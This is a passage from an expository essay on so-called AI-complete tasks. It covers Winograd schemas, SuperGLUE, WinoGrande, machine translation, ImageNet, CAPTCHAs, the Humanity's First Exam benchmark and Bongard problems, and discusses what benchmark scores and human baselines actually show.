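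The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. In the preliminary round, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from literature and the press. The best system scored 58 percent. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones.

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict words, changed this within three years. One method replaces "it" with each candidate, giving "because the trophy is too large" and "because the suitcase is too large", and chooses the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. This method scored 64 percent on the original schemas in 2018. Researchers then fine-tuned larger models, which means they trained them further on similar problems. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another team passed 90 percent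 that November.

Machines passed the human baseline on broader tests at about the same time. GLUE, introduced in 2018, averaged scores on nine language tasks. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured the human baseline with crowd workers, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The workers averaged 87.1. The best machine score rose from 70.0 at GLUE's launch to 88.4 by early July 2019.

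*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE with eight mostly harder tasks that most college-educated English speakers could still do. In one, the program reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must decide whether the cause was the rising sun or someone cutting the grass. In another, it must decide whether "board" has the same meaning in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. A third uses pronoun problems like Winograd's. *DeBERTa* (2020) describes the Microsoft model that first passed the human average on the test, a little over a year and a half after SuperGLUE's release.

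| Test | Date | Best machine score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun problems, 2016 competition | 2016 | 58 | 90.9 |
| Original Winograd schemas | May 2019 | 72.5 | 92.1 to 96.5 |
| GLUE average | July 2019 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| Original Winograd schemas | November 2019 | 90.1 | 92.1 to 96.5 |
| SuperGLUE average | December 29, 2020 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| SuperGLUE average | January 6, 2021 | 90.3 | 89.8 |

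*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that machines had a higher average score than people but were not better at every task. The DeBERTa model that scored 89.9 beat people on three of the eight tasks and lost on the other five. The ranking also depended on how the average was calculated. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) used a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low scores, and included two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out. People then scored higher than machines, 88.7 to 87.6.

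The human scores deserve as much suspicion as the machine scores. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that people and machines had mostly answered different sets of questions. On one yes-or-no task, researchers tested people on 100 questions, about 3 percent of the set that machines answered. Workers on another task earned $3.60 an hour, which may have been too little to keep their full attention. Some answer keys also contained errors. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks "true" for the statement that washing your hair with it is bad.

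Tedeschi and colleagues also reproduced the scores of the five best systems of the time. On the word-meaning task, which is the closest of the eight tasks to Bar-Hillel's problem, people still did better, scoring 80 percent while the systems scored about 77 percent. On the pronoun task, the systems scored between 95.9 and 98.6 percent.

### What the schemas had measured

The designers of the Winograd schemas did not remove every shortcut. In one example, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the speaker now has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so a program can choose the right answer by word association. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set have this flaw. That is too few to explain scores of 90 percent, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other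 236 would score about 57 percent.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that models were also using patterns too subtle for people to notice. They paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands of similar problems, kept the 53,000 that other workers found valid, and set aside 6,000 to fine-tune a language model called RoBERTa. They then used RoBERTa to convert each remaining problem into a list of numbers. Sixty-four simple classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of 10,000 problems, predicted from the numbers alone whether the first or second answer was correct. The researchers removed up to 500 of the most predictable problems and repeated the process until few predictable ones were left, which reduced the set to about 12,000 problems.

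People scored 94.0 percent on the WinoGrande problems that remained after filtering, while the best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scored 79.1 percent. Yet a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 90.1 percent on the original Winograd schemas. Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that existing tests probably overestimate machines' common sense, because machines may be choosing the right answers without using it.

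The evidence for this is mixed. The filter used RoBERTa's own representations, so some of RoBERTa's drop in score came from how the problems were selected. Some of the discarded problems also look fair. In one, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, and the model must work out which of them "he" is when "he" is called weak or strong. A person would connect weakness with easy walls and call it common sense, but Sakaguchi and colleagues count the problem as having a shortcut, since a model can match a negative word with a negative description. Training on WinoGrande also raised the score on SuperGLUE's cause-and-effect task from 86.4 to 90.6 percent, which suggests that the model learned more than the quirks of one set of pronoun problems.

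Later models narrowed the gap without training on thousands of practice problems. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande in 2023 after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. This makes it less likely that high scores come from fine-tuning on the test's patterns. However, the problems were on the web, so some may have been in GPT-4's training data.

Kocijan and colleagues were more critical of the original challenge. They considered the schemas easy for people and easy to score, as planned, but not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. The designers had assumed that a program could resolve the pronouns only by using common sense, because people seem to do it that way. They had also assumed that a program that could resolve them would have common sense in general, and would even be able to act intelligently. Kocijan and colleagues now consider all these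 assumptions mistaken. The first resembles the claim about what AI-complete tasks require, and the others resemble the claim that a program able to do one such task could do the rest.

Part of their argument relied on how poorly the systems of 2022 did at other tasks, and is now out of date. Their objection to the test itself still holds. A few hundred short sentences cannot cover common sense, and only one schema in the collection deals with what one person believes about another's beliefs. They suggested less tidy tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do such things every day, which is better evidence of breadth than success on the schemas, though harder to score.

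### Translation in 2025 and 2026

Bar-Hillel began with translation, and researchers still have people judge it. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) gives many systems the same texts to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, with human evaluation for half of the pairs. Machine translation of general texts had come close to human quality in several languages, so the organizers chose harder material, supplied whole documents and hired professional annotators. The systems were still weak on long specialist documents, such as financial reports.

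Current translation methods have little in common with the dictionaries and rules of 1960. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used the same procedure to enter all 23 of the task's translation directions. A language model drafts a translation, then produces further versions when prompted to refine it. Language models then compare each version with every other, and the version with the most wins becomes the entry. Nobody has to write down how big a toy box is, so if the system needs that fact, it has to come from what the models learned in training.

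In a way this vindicates Weaver. The sentences around an ambiguous word may not indicate the relative sizes of boxes and pens, but billions of other sentences contain evidence of them. Bar-Hillel correctly argued that a translator needs something like a universal encyclopedia, but he mistakenly thought that nobody could supply one.

Languages with little written text are harder because those traces are scarce. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new translation directions from English into Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of northern Italy, and into Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia. The conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a paper titled "Learning the Limits of LLM Adaptation for Ligurian and Ladin" and a Northern Sámi system that Flammie Pirinen built with the older method of dictionaries and rules.

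Machine translation nevertheless covers a growing number of languages. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) presents an openly available translation system for an Amazonian language and a repeatable procedure for assembling the texts the system needs. It cites *Omnilingual MT*, a 2026 paper on translation for 1,600 languages. However, a study in the 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* found that the choice of languages in multilingual test sets tends to make models look better at low-resource languages than they are.

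Performance is similarly uneven on tasks other than translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested models in 30 languages on five kinds of problem, including linguistic reasoning and summarizing a text in another language. They called the remaining difficulties "persistent hurdles". The overview of the 2026 edition is subtitled "Small Models Are Not Yet Polyglots".

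A machine's poor translation into Northern Sámi is weak evidence about whether translation needs general intelligence. A well-read person who has never studied the language cannot translate into it either, and both lack knowledge of Sámi rather than of the world. The machine's failure matters more to people who define general intelligence as the ability to learn. A trained linguist can make real progress in a new language with a grammar, a dictionary and a few speakers to question, and a machine that needs far more text lacks an ability that the linguist has.

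### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has revived Shapiro's argument and applied it to language models. He considers language an "AGI-complete" task, according to Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). A language model, like a chess engine, trains on one narrow task, predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas argues that this task is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world. For example, a model is more likely to correctly continue "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, so I need a bigger" if it has learned how containers work.

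He adds that a system that has mastered language can receive any request people can put into words, so the range of things it can do becomes open-ended. Conversation meets Yampolskiy's criterion for AI-completeness for a similar reason. Today's models can also call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser, and in a 2023 essay he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already declared that AGI had arrived. As evidence, they cited language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

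The conclusion depends on the definition of AGI. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If AGI must match people on most cognitive tasks, the ability to attempt any task is not enough. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, also in Musser's article, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

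Prediction may require world knowledge, which supports the requirement claim, but this does not show that every good language system will be broad. Specialized translation models, such as those in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are a possible test, since one might translate as well as a professional but be able to do little else.

### Thought without language, language without understanding

Musser notes that some people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. This shows that a person can keep a great deal of intelligence without language, so general intelligence does not consist of language, at least in humans.

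Bar-Hillel and Shapiro held that full command of a language requires intelligence. People who have intelligence without language are not a counterexample to this claim. A counterexample would be someone who understood everything anybody said but could not reason about any of it. Such a person is hard to imagine, since following an argument is already a kind of reasoning.

Aphasia suggests that "using a language" covers two kinds of ability. One is command of words and grammar, which brain damage can destroy separately. The other is everything a speaker draws on to work out what a sentence implies and what to say next. Only the second makes language a candidate for AI-completeness, and a machine could in principle have the first without much of the second. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. Experiments can help test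 this claim, for example by damaging part of a model to see whether this harms one ability and spares the other.

Another objection is that fluent output does not show understanding. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 with a thought experiment, which Sugawara and Tsugita retell and criticize in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023). Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of their messages without seeing what the words refer to. Eventually it starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other person asks how to build a coconut catapult or what to do about an approaching bear, it has no useful answer.

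According to the octopus story, a system trained only on text will fail when it has to deal with something new. This prediction about behavior bears directly on whether machines can do the task, and tests can prove it wrong. Sugawara and Tsugita report one reply, that text from the web may well contain enough about sticks and bears for a model to give sensible advice. They add that a human might fail the octopus's test too. The progress of language models since 2020 supports the reply, though how well they cope with real novelty is a separate question. The complaints about shortcuts in the schemas, unfair human baselines and rare languages are also about behavior, and better tests or better systems can address them.

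Bender and Koller's other argument rests on their definition of meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate by them. On this definition, a system trained only on forms cannot have learned the relation, so it does not understand language, however well it talks. Like Searle's Chinese Room, this argument concerns only inner understanding, so it is not evidence against the claim that machines can do what native speakers do.

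Sugawara and Tsugita propose treating a language test as evidence of understanding, not as a definition of it. Those who use the test should state which skills, texts and purposes it is meant to cover, and then decide how strong the evidence has to be. For example, a publisher who wants novels translated from Czech into Vietnamese can have bilingual readers compare the machine's work with a professional's, and act on the result without deciding whether the machine understands anything.

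## Computer vision

Bar-Hillel had explained by 1960 why machine translation was hard. Vision looked easier because people see without effort, and many researchers expected quick progress. They began to call vision AI-complete only after decades of trying.

### The Summer Vision Project

Seymour Papert's *The Summer Vision Project* (1966) proposed that the summer workers of MIT's AI group build "a significant part of a visual system". Their program would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe each region's shape and surface, and finally name the objects by matching them against a stored vocabulary. The side of a cylinder seen from slightly above, for example, is bounded by two parallel straight lines, one edge that bulges outward and one that curves inward.

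The goal for July was to analyze scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with evenly colored faces against a plain background. In August the workers were to move on to objects with busier surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

According to a popular story, MIT thought computer vision so simple that it gave the whole problem to an undergraduate for the summer. The computer scientist Matthew Turk (2016) considers the story only partly true. In *50 years of computer vision*, he recalls Marvin Minsky, a founder of the laboratory, telling a class that the group had not been so naive. The memo described one specific early project, and the undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, ran it because the group wanted a fresh perspective. Papert's text supports this, since it proposes only part of a visual system. Even so, the plan to get from plain bricks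 to cups in two months was optimistic.

The neuroscientist David Marr joined the same laboratory in the 1970s to find out what was difficult about seeing by trying to program it. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of a 1982 book, Marr wrote that almost no one in the 1960s had realized machine vision was difficult. He thought this was because people are so good at seeing.

The first difficulty was finding the edges of objects. A program can look for places where image brightness changes sharply, but an important edge may produce no such change. A textured surface produces many false edges, and a real edge often fades out after a short distance.

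Some researchers fell back on scenes of white blocks on a black background, and succeeded. David Waltz listed the ways edges can meet at the corner of a block. His program then ruled out any interpretation of a drawing in which an edge would be convex at one end and concave at the other, often leaving only one. Researchers hoped to extend such methods to ordinary scenes, but Marr reports that this did not work.

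*Computer Vision* (Szeliski, 2022), a standard textbook, gives a more general reason for the difficulty. Vision is an inverse problem, meaning that a program has to infer causes from effects that do not fully determine them. For example, a white square in shadow that receives 10 units of light and reflects 80 percent of it sends 8 units to the camera, and so does a dark square in the sun that receives 80 units and reflects 10 percent. A person sees one square as white and the other as dark, but both have the same brightness value in the image, so a program can tell them apart only by working out where the shadow falls.

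### What it means to interpret an image

Shapiro defined vision as interpreting the images that fall on the retina or on a camera lens. He argued that if "interpreting" is taken broadly enough, the task may need general intelligence, and a system that interprets images correctly must have it.

A program can correctly label the objects in a photograph without inferring what is happening. For example, a photograph might show a car at the side of a country road with its hood up, a woman in a wedding dress sitting on the guardrail, and a man in a suit holding a phone to his ear. A program that labels objects would correctly return "car", "road", "woman", "dress", "guardrail", "man", "suit" and "phone". A person would say that the car has broken down on the way to a wedding, that the man is calling for help, and that the guests may have to wait.

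The same eight labels would also fit a picture in which the hood is closed and the man is using the phone to photograph his bride. To tell the two stories apart, a viewer has to notice how the objects are arranged and know something about engines, phones and weddings. Bar-Hillel made a similar argument about a sentence, using the example of the box in the pen.

Shapiro's definition is broader still, because it counts a printed page of text among the scenes that a vision system may have to interpret. Anyone can print a question and hold it up to a camera, so if interpreting the page includes answering the question, vision meets Yampolskiy's criterion for AI-completeness, even when reductions may only change the format of a problem. This proof is easy but not very informative, because the difficulty lies in answering the questions, and vision is needed only to read them.

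Narrowly defined, vision means finding and naming the objects in an image. Shapiro's argument does not apply to that task, though the failures of the 1960s and 1970s had shown that the task was hard.

### ImageNet

Progress on naming objects came from a very large set of examples. ImageNet, released in 2009, contains more than 14 million images, which crowd workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training images. Every team trained on the same images, and the organizers scored every program on the same unseen ones. A program could make five guesses for each image and was marked wrong only if none of them was the right category.

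*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates from the contest. The table adds a result published between contests, in February 2015.

| Date | System | Error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner, with hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| February 2015 | Microsoft's network, between contests | 4.94 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
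| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1 percent, comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the contest organizers' report, and is the error rate of one annotator on 1,500 images. GoogLeNet got 6.8 percent of the same images wrong. A second annotator, who labeled 258 images, had an error rate of 12.0 percent. The annotators had first studied the categories, since few people know all thousand, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. The paper also estimates that an "optimistic" human, who is right whenever either annotator is right, would have an error rate of 2.4 percent.

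Machines passed the 5.1 percent figure a few months later, when the Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94 percent in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). Many accounts, including *Introduction to Computer Vision*, instead credit ResNet, which won the contest later that year by a clearer margin. The February lead was so small that the annotator would still have been ahead with three fewer mistakes in 1,500 images. The two annotators' scores differed far more from each other than the better one's did from the machine's, so the human figure probably reflects how well somebody had studied the categories as much as how well people see. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not mean that machines recognized objects better than people in general.

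Either way, machine error soon fell below the human figure. The organizers ended the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error was slightly below even the optimistic estimate of human error.

### A specialized solution

All the winners from 2012 on were convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The next layer does the same with these records, so early layers respond to edges and spots of color, and later ones to wheels or ears. The last layer gives one score for each of the 1,000 categories. During training, the computer compares the scores with the correct label and slightly adjusts the numbers in the filters to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, using more than a million images.

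Nobody called these networks generally intelligent. AlexNet could not answer a question, count the dogs in a picture or recognize a category outside its list. It could label images well without these abilities because the task had been reduced to choosing among 1,000 names, with about 1,200 examples of each. Good performance on this version of the task therefore did not require general intelligence.

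Defenders of the label can reply that classifying web photographs does not amount to human-level vision, and later tests support them. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs that crowd workers took in their own homes. The instructions specified how to turn each object, which room to put it in and where to stand, so the set includes objects in unusual positions, such as chairs lying on their backs. Leading ImageNet classifiers were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

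People usually photograph a chair upright on a floor, and the networks had learned to rely on such regularities without learning what a chair looks like from every side, let alone what it is for. Tests like this showed that ImageNet had poor construct validity as a measure of human-like object recognition, but not that better recognition would take general intelligence. Later networks, trained on far larger and more varied collections of images, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

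### CAPTCHAs

When computer vision was still poor, websites used pictures of distorted letters to block programs that opened email accounts by the thousand. They admitted only visitors who could type the letters. Such a test is called a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A computer takes the role of the Turing test's interrogator. Because it creates each picture from a known set of letters, it can grade a test that it could not pass itself.

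In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues, whose definition of a hard AI problem came out of their work on CAPTCHAs, argued that a CAPTCHA was useful whether or not a program could pass it. Websites could use it to tell humans from programs until someone wrote a program that passed it, and that person would have solved a problem that AI specialists considered hard.

This argument leaves out attackers who do not use programs. Yampolskiy describes services that hired low-paid workers in developing countries to solve the puzzles, which defeats the test without advancing AI.

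Machines can now solve the common types of image CAPTCHA, including distorted text and grids of photographs in which the visitor has to pick out objects such as traffic lights. The second outcome that von Ahn and colleagues described has therefore come about, and computer vision has advanced. But a program that reads distorted letters may be unable to do anything else, and they promised only this kind of narrow progress in their 2003 paper.

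Specialized programs eventually solved CAPTCHAs, which some people had taken for AI-complete tasks. These people had seen that everybody could solve CAPTCHAs and no program could, and had inferred that the difference was general intelligence. The gap was wide enough that companies based their security on it for years. CAPTCHAs may even be unusually well suited to specialized programs, because they have to be short, have a definite answer and come in endless similar copies, which makes it easy to train a program on them.

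### Humanity's First Exam

Current systems are much broader. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so the same system can list the objects in the wedding picture, explain what has gone wrong and write a message to the guests. As late as 2021, Szeliski wrote in the final draft of his textbook that nobody had come close to making a computer explain an image as well as a two-year-old. These models now routinely explain ordinary photographs, but they still make mistakes, often on questions that seem easier.

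*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, contains 544 such questions in 136 groups of four, and 316 of the questions include an image. One image shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in the foreground without steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the color of the third letter of each word.

The researchers started from embarrassing AI failures that people had posted on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants, for example with different names or a different layout, and kept those that at least one model also got wrong.

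Four people tried the first question in each group, using only pen and paper, and the group of questions was kept if at least three of them answered correctly. People got 90.8 percent of the remaining questions right and typically needed about a minute per question.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The simplest score is the share of right answers, which estimates how often a model is right on a single try. The stricter score estimates the chance that a model would get a whole group right four times over, with 16 correct answers out of 16. For a question that a model answered correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

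C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The score for a group is the product of these four chances. If a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a group, one of the four chances falls to 5/15, and so the group's score is one third, even though 96 percent of the answers were right.

The table shows the five best models and three others. All figures are percentages.

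| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 49.7 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 4.1 |

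The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent on the stricter score. They rarely lacked an ability altogether. Each got at least one question right in every group, and most of the groups they failed had just one troublesome question.

Nobody measured people on the stricter score, so the results don't show that people are more reliable. On a single try the best models beat them, even though the selection favored questions that people found easy and earlier models had failed. If a person had an independent 90.8 percent chance of being right each time, all 16 answers would be right only about 21 percent of the time. This estimate is surely too low, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions. The same calculation gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70 percent, but it scored 92.4. Still, the calculation shows that 16 correct answers out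 of 16 is a demanding standard for people too.

### Where the mistakes are

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31 percent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Many wrong answers were close to correct, and more than half of the counting errors were off by one. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, often caused mistakes. A separate language model classified the mistakes, so the percentages are approximate, but a second classifying model gave almost the same figure for perception.

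More reasoning improved performance on other tasks far more than on vision. Models can write out a chain of thought before they answer, and users can often set how much effort the model puts into it. When Kelly and colleagues raised this setting from low to high for Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision questions. Longer reasoning can correct a calculation error, but it does not help much if the model has misperceived the picture.

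People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

*MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) separates seeing from reasoning more directly, using five kinds of puzzle that people solve by picturing things in their heads. In one, the model sees a sheet of paper that has been folded several times and punched with a hole, and has to pick out how the sheet will look unfolded. In another, it has to get a red car out of a crowded parking lot by moving the other vehicles backward and forward. Each puzzle has five levels of difficulty, set by the number of steps in the solution.

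The main models in the study were Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL. Gemini 3 Pro did best. The others could not reliably beat chance even on one-step puzzles, except in the task of fitting shapes into an outline. On five-step puzzles, every model scored at or below chance. Versions of Gemini that could draw pictures as they reasoned generally did no better, and on most tasks they failed to use correct drawings even when the researchers supplied them.

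Zeller and colleagues then gave some of the models the parking puzzle in words and numbers, listing the position, size and direction of every vehicle. A person would find this version much harder than the picture. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did as well on it as people did on the original puzzle. The human group was small, with five doctoral students, two of them among the study's lead researchers, but the more important comparison is between the models' results on the two versions. The models could work out which vehicles to move once they knew where the vehicles were, but they could not get that information from the picture.

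The Jargon File and Shapiro classed vision as AI-complete for a different reason, which was that interpreting a scene takes knowledge and intelligence. Vision-language models have a great deal of knowledge and can reason about what a scene means. Many of their remaining errors are in finding out what is where, the part of vision that Papert hoped to program over a summer. A model may correctly explain why the bride is sitting on a guardrail and then miscount the people in the picture. Being able to reason about a scene therefore doesn't guarantee perceiving it accurately, and the ImageNet networks had already shown that a system could label objects well without reasoning about them.

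The weakness may not last. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, and Google and OpenAI have since released Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 has a strict score of 62.4 percent for vision, up from 30.5 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The strict score for questions about space and position rose from 33.4 to 74.3 percent.

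## Bongard problems

A Bongard problem is a visual puzzle made of twelve pictures, six on the left and six on the right. The pictures on the left share a property that those on the right lack, and the solver has to state the rule that separates them. In most problems the right-hand pictures share a contrasting property, so a full answer gives a rule for each side, such as "triangles" and "quadrilaterals". The original pictures are small black-and-white drawings of shapes, lines and dots. The solver needs little everyday knowledge, but has to see the drawings accurately and work out which of their features matter.

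### An easy problem and a hard one

Problem 6 of the original hundred has triangles on the left and quadrilaterals on the right. In *Bongard in Wonderland* (2025), Wüst, Woydt and colleagues report that 15 of the 20 people tested solved it. Yet "shapes with an odd number of corners" and "shapes with fewer than four sides" also separate the two sides. These two rules sort all twelve pictures the same way but would sort a pentagon differently, because it has an odd number of corners but more than four sides.

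Many other rules will fit by accident. Suppose a feature is true of a random picture half the time. The chance that it is true of all six pictures on the left and none of the six on the right is (1/2)<sup>12</sup>, or 1 in 4,096. A solver who tried a million such features, all unrelated to the puzzle's design, would expect about 244 of them to separate the two sides. The solver therefore has to guess which rule the designer meant, and people do this by preferring rules that seem simple and natural.

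Problem 19 is much harder. Each picture contains a shape that narrows to a neck, like a dumbbell or an hourglass. The neck runs horizontally in the pictures on the left and vertically in those on the right. The solver has to notice the narrowing, treat it as a part with its own direction, and compare that direction across the pictures. Checking the usual features, such as size, number, color and whether the lines are straight, will not reveal the answer. Only 6 of the 20 people solved the problem.

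In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) consider the essence of the puzzles to be that the solver must come up with new visual features for each problem. They contrast Bongard problems with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test with plainer shapes and deeper logic. Even a very simple rule can be hard to find if the drawings disguise it. None of the 20 people solved problem 90, where the rule is just "three" versus "five".

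### From Bongard's book to the AI-complete label

The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published the hundred problems in 1967, in an appendix to a book on pattern recognition, as a challenge for computer vision. An English translation followed in 1970. Bongard credited the ideas to joint work with three colleagues. In 1975, one of them, V. V. Maksimov, described a program that learned to classify geometric drawings.

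Douglas Hofstadter made Bongard problems widely known in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. By then he had invented 56 more, and he wrote that skill at solving them lies "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence", if such a thing exists. Harry Foundalis built Phaeaco for his 2006 doctoral dissertation at Indiana University. The program, a cognitive architecture inspired by the puzzles, models how people perceive things and form concepts.

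*Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018) reports that one early program could reliably solve only about 10 of the 100 problems, and that another early approach avoided computer vision completely. The 2018 paper instead defines a small formal language for describing pictures and searches for the sentences that best describe a given problem. Wüst and colleagues report that in a later version of this work, the most probable sentences agreed reasonably well with Bongard's own solutions for a subset of 35 problems. A solver that relies on such a language cannot find a rule that the language's fixed vocabulary cannot express.

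The best argument for calling Bongard problems AI-complete, as Šekrst did in 2020, is that the set of possible rules is open-ended. A program that measures only size, color and number cannot solve the neck problem, and if someone adds a neck detector, the next problem may be about the direction of a spiral or the letter A. The solver also needs some idea of what another person would find worth pointing out, and has to put the rule into words.

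The argument gives more support to the claim that solving Bongard problems requires general intelligence than to the claim that a solver could do everything else. Yampolskiy's criterion would require turning any question into a Bongard problem just by changing its format. This is possible for many yes-or-no questions if the pictures may contain anything. For example, one could test whether a poem is sad by printing six sad poems on the left and six cheerful ones on the right, then asking which side the new poem belongs on. But the difficulty would then lie in judging poems rather than in solving visual puzzles.

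Bongard's original hundred problems are geometric drawings with known answers, so a program could solve them all with a stored list of a hundred sentences. The label "AI-complete" is meaningful only if it applies to the skill of solving new Bongard problems, of which the original hundred are a sample.

### Newer puzzles, and choosing a side

A hundred problems are too few to train a neural network, so researchers have made larger sets. Bongard-LOGO (2020) contains drawings made by short programs in LOGO, a language for drawing with a moving pen. Bongard-HOI (2022) uses photographs, and its rules concern what people are doing with objects. Bongard-OpenWorld (2023) also uses photographs, but its rules can be anything that might appear in a caption, such as "a group photo at a wedding reception".

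The photographs made the puzzles more realistic and changed what they test. Wedding receptions appear in many of the captions used to train vision-language models, whereas few captions mention necks. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore made Bongard-RWR, which expresses the abstract concepts of the original problems in real-world images. According to the paper's 2024 version, they translated some problems automatically and made others by hand, building a scene and photographing it.

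*Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) extended the set to 5,400 problems. One model described hand-picked images and wrote new descriptions that fitted the same concept. Another model turned the new descriptions into realistic pictures, and people checked that each picture showed the intended concept. Vision-language models could recognize coarse concepts but consistently had trouble with fine ones.

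Most of the newer sets also changed the question. The solver sees the two groups and one additional picture, and has to say which side the additional picture belongs on. A computer can grade such answers without having to interpret a sentence, but a solver who guesses will be right half the time. If a solver knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the problems and guesses at the rest, the score *s* will be

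*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*s* − 1.

Someone who knew the answer to 24 percent of the problems and tossed a coin for the others would score 62 percent on average.

Choosing a side does not require a rule in words either. *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o did poorly on Bongard-LOGO compared with a much simpler method called SVM-Mimic. SVM-Mimic is named after the support vector machine, a standard algorithm that draws a boundary between two sets of points. A program can use such a boundary to put a new picture on the correct side without describing what the pictures have in common. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, which had probably seen few drawings of this kind in training.

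### Eight models and twenty people

Wüst and colleagues went back to Bongard's hundred problems and the original task of stating the rule. They showed each of eight vision-language models every problem three times, as a single image with all twelve drawings. GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing them with the published solutions. In other trials, the models only had to pick the correct pair of rules from a list of either all 100 pairs or 10. The table shows the number of problems solved, averaged over the three tries.

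| Model | States the rule | Picks from 100 | Picks from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
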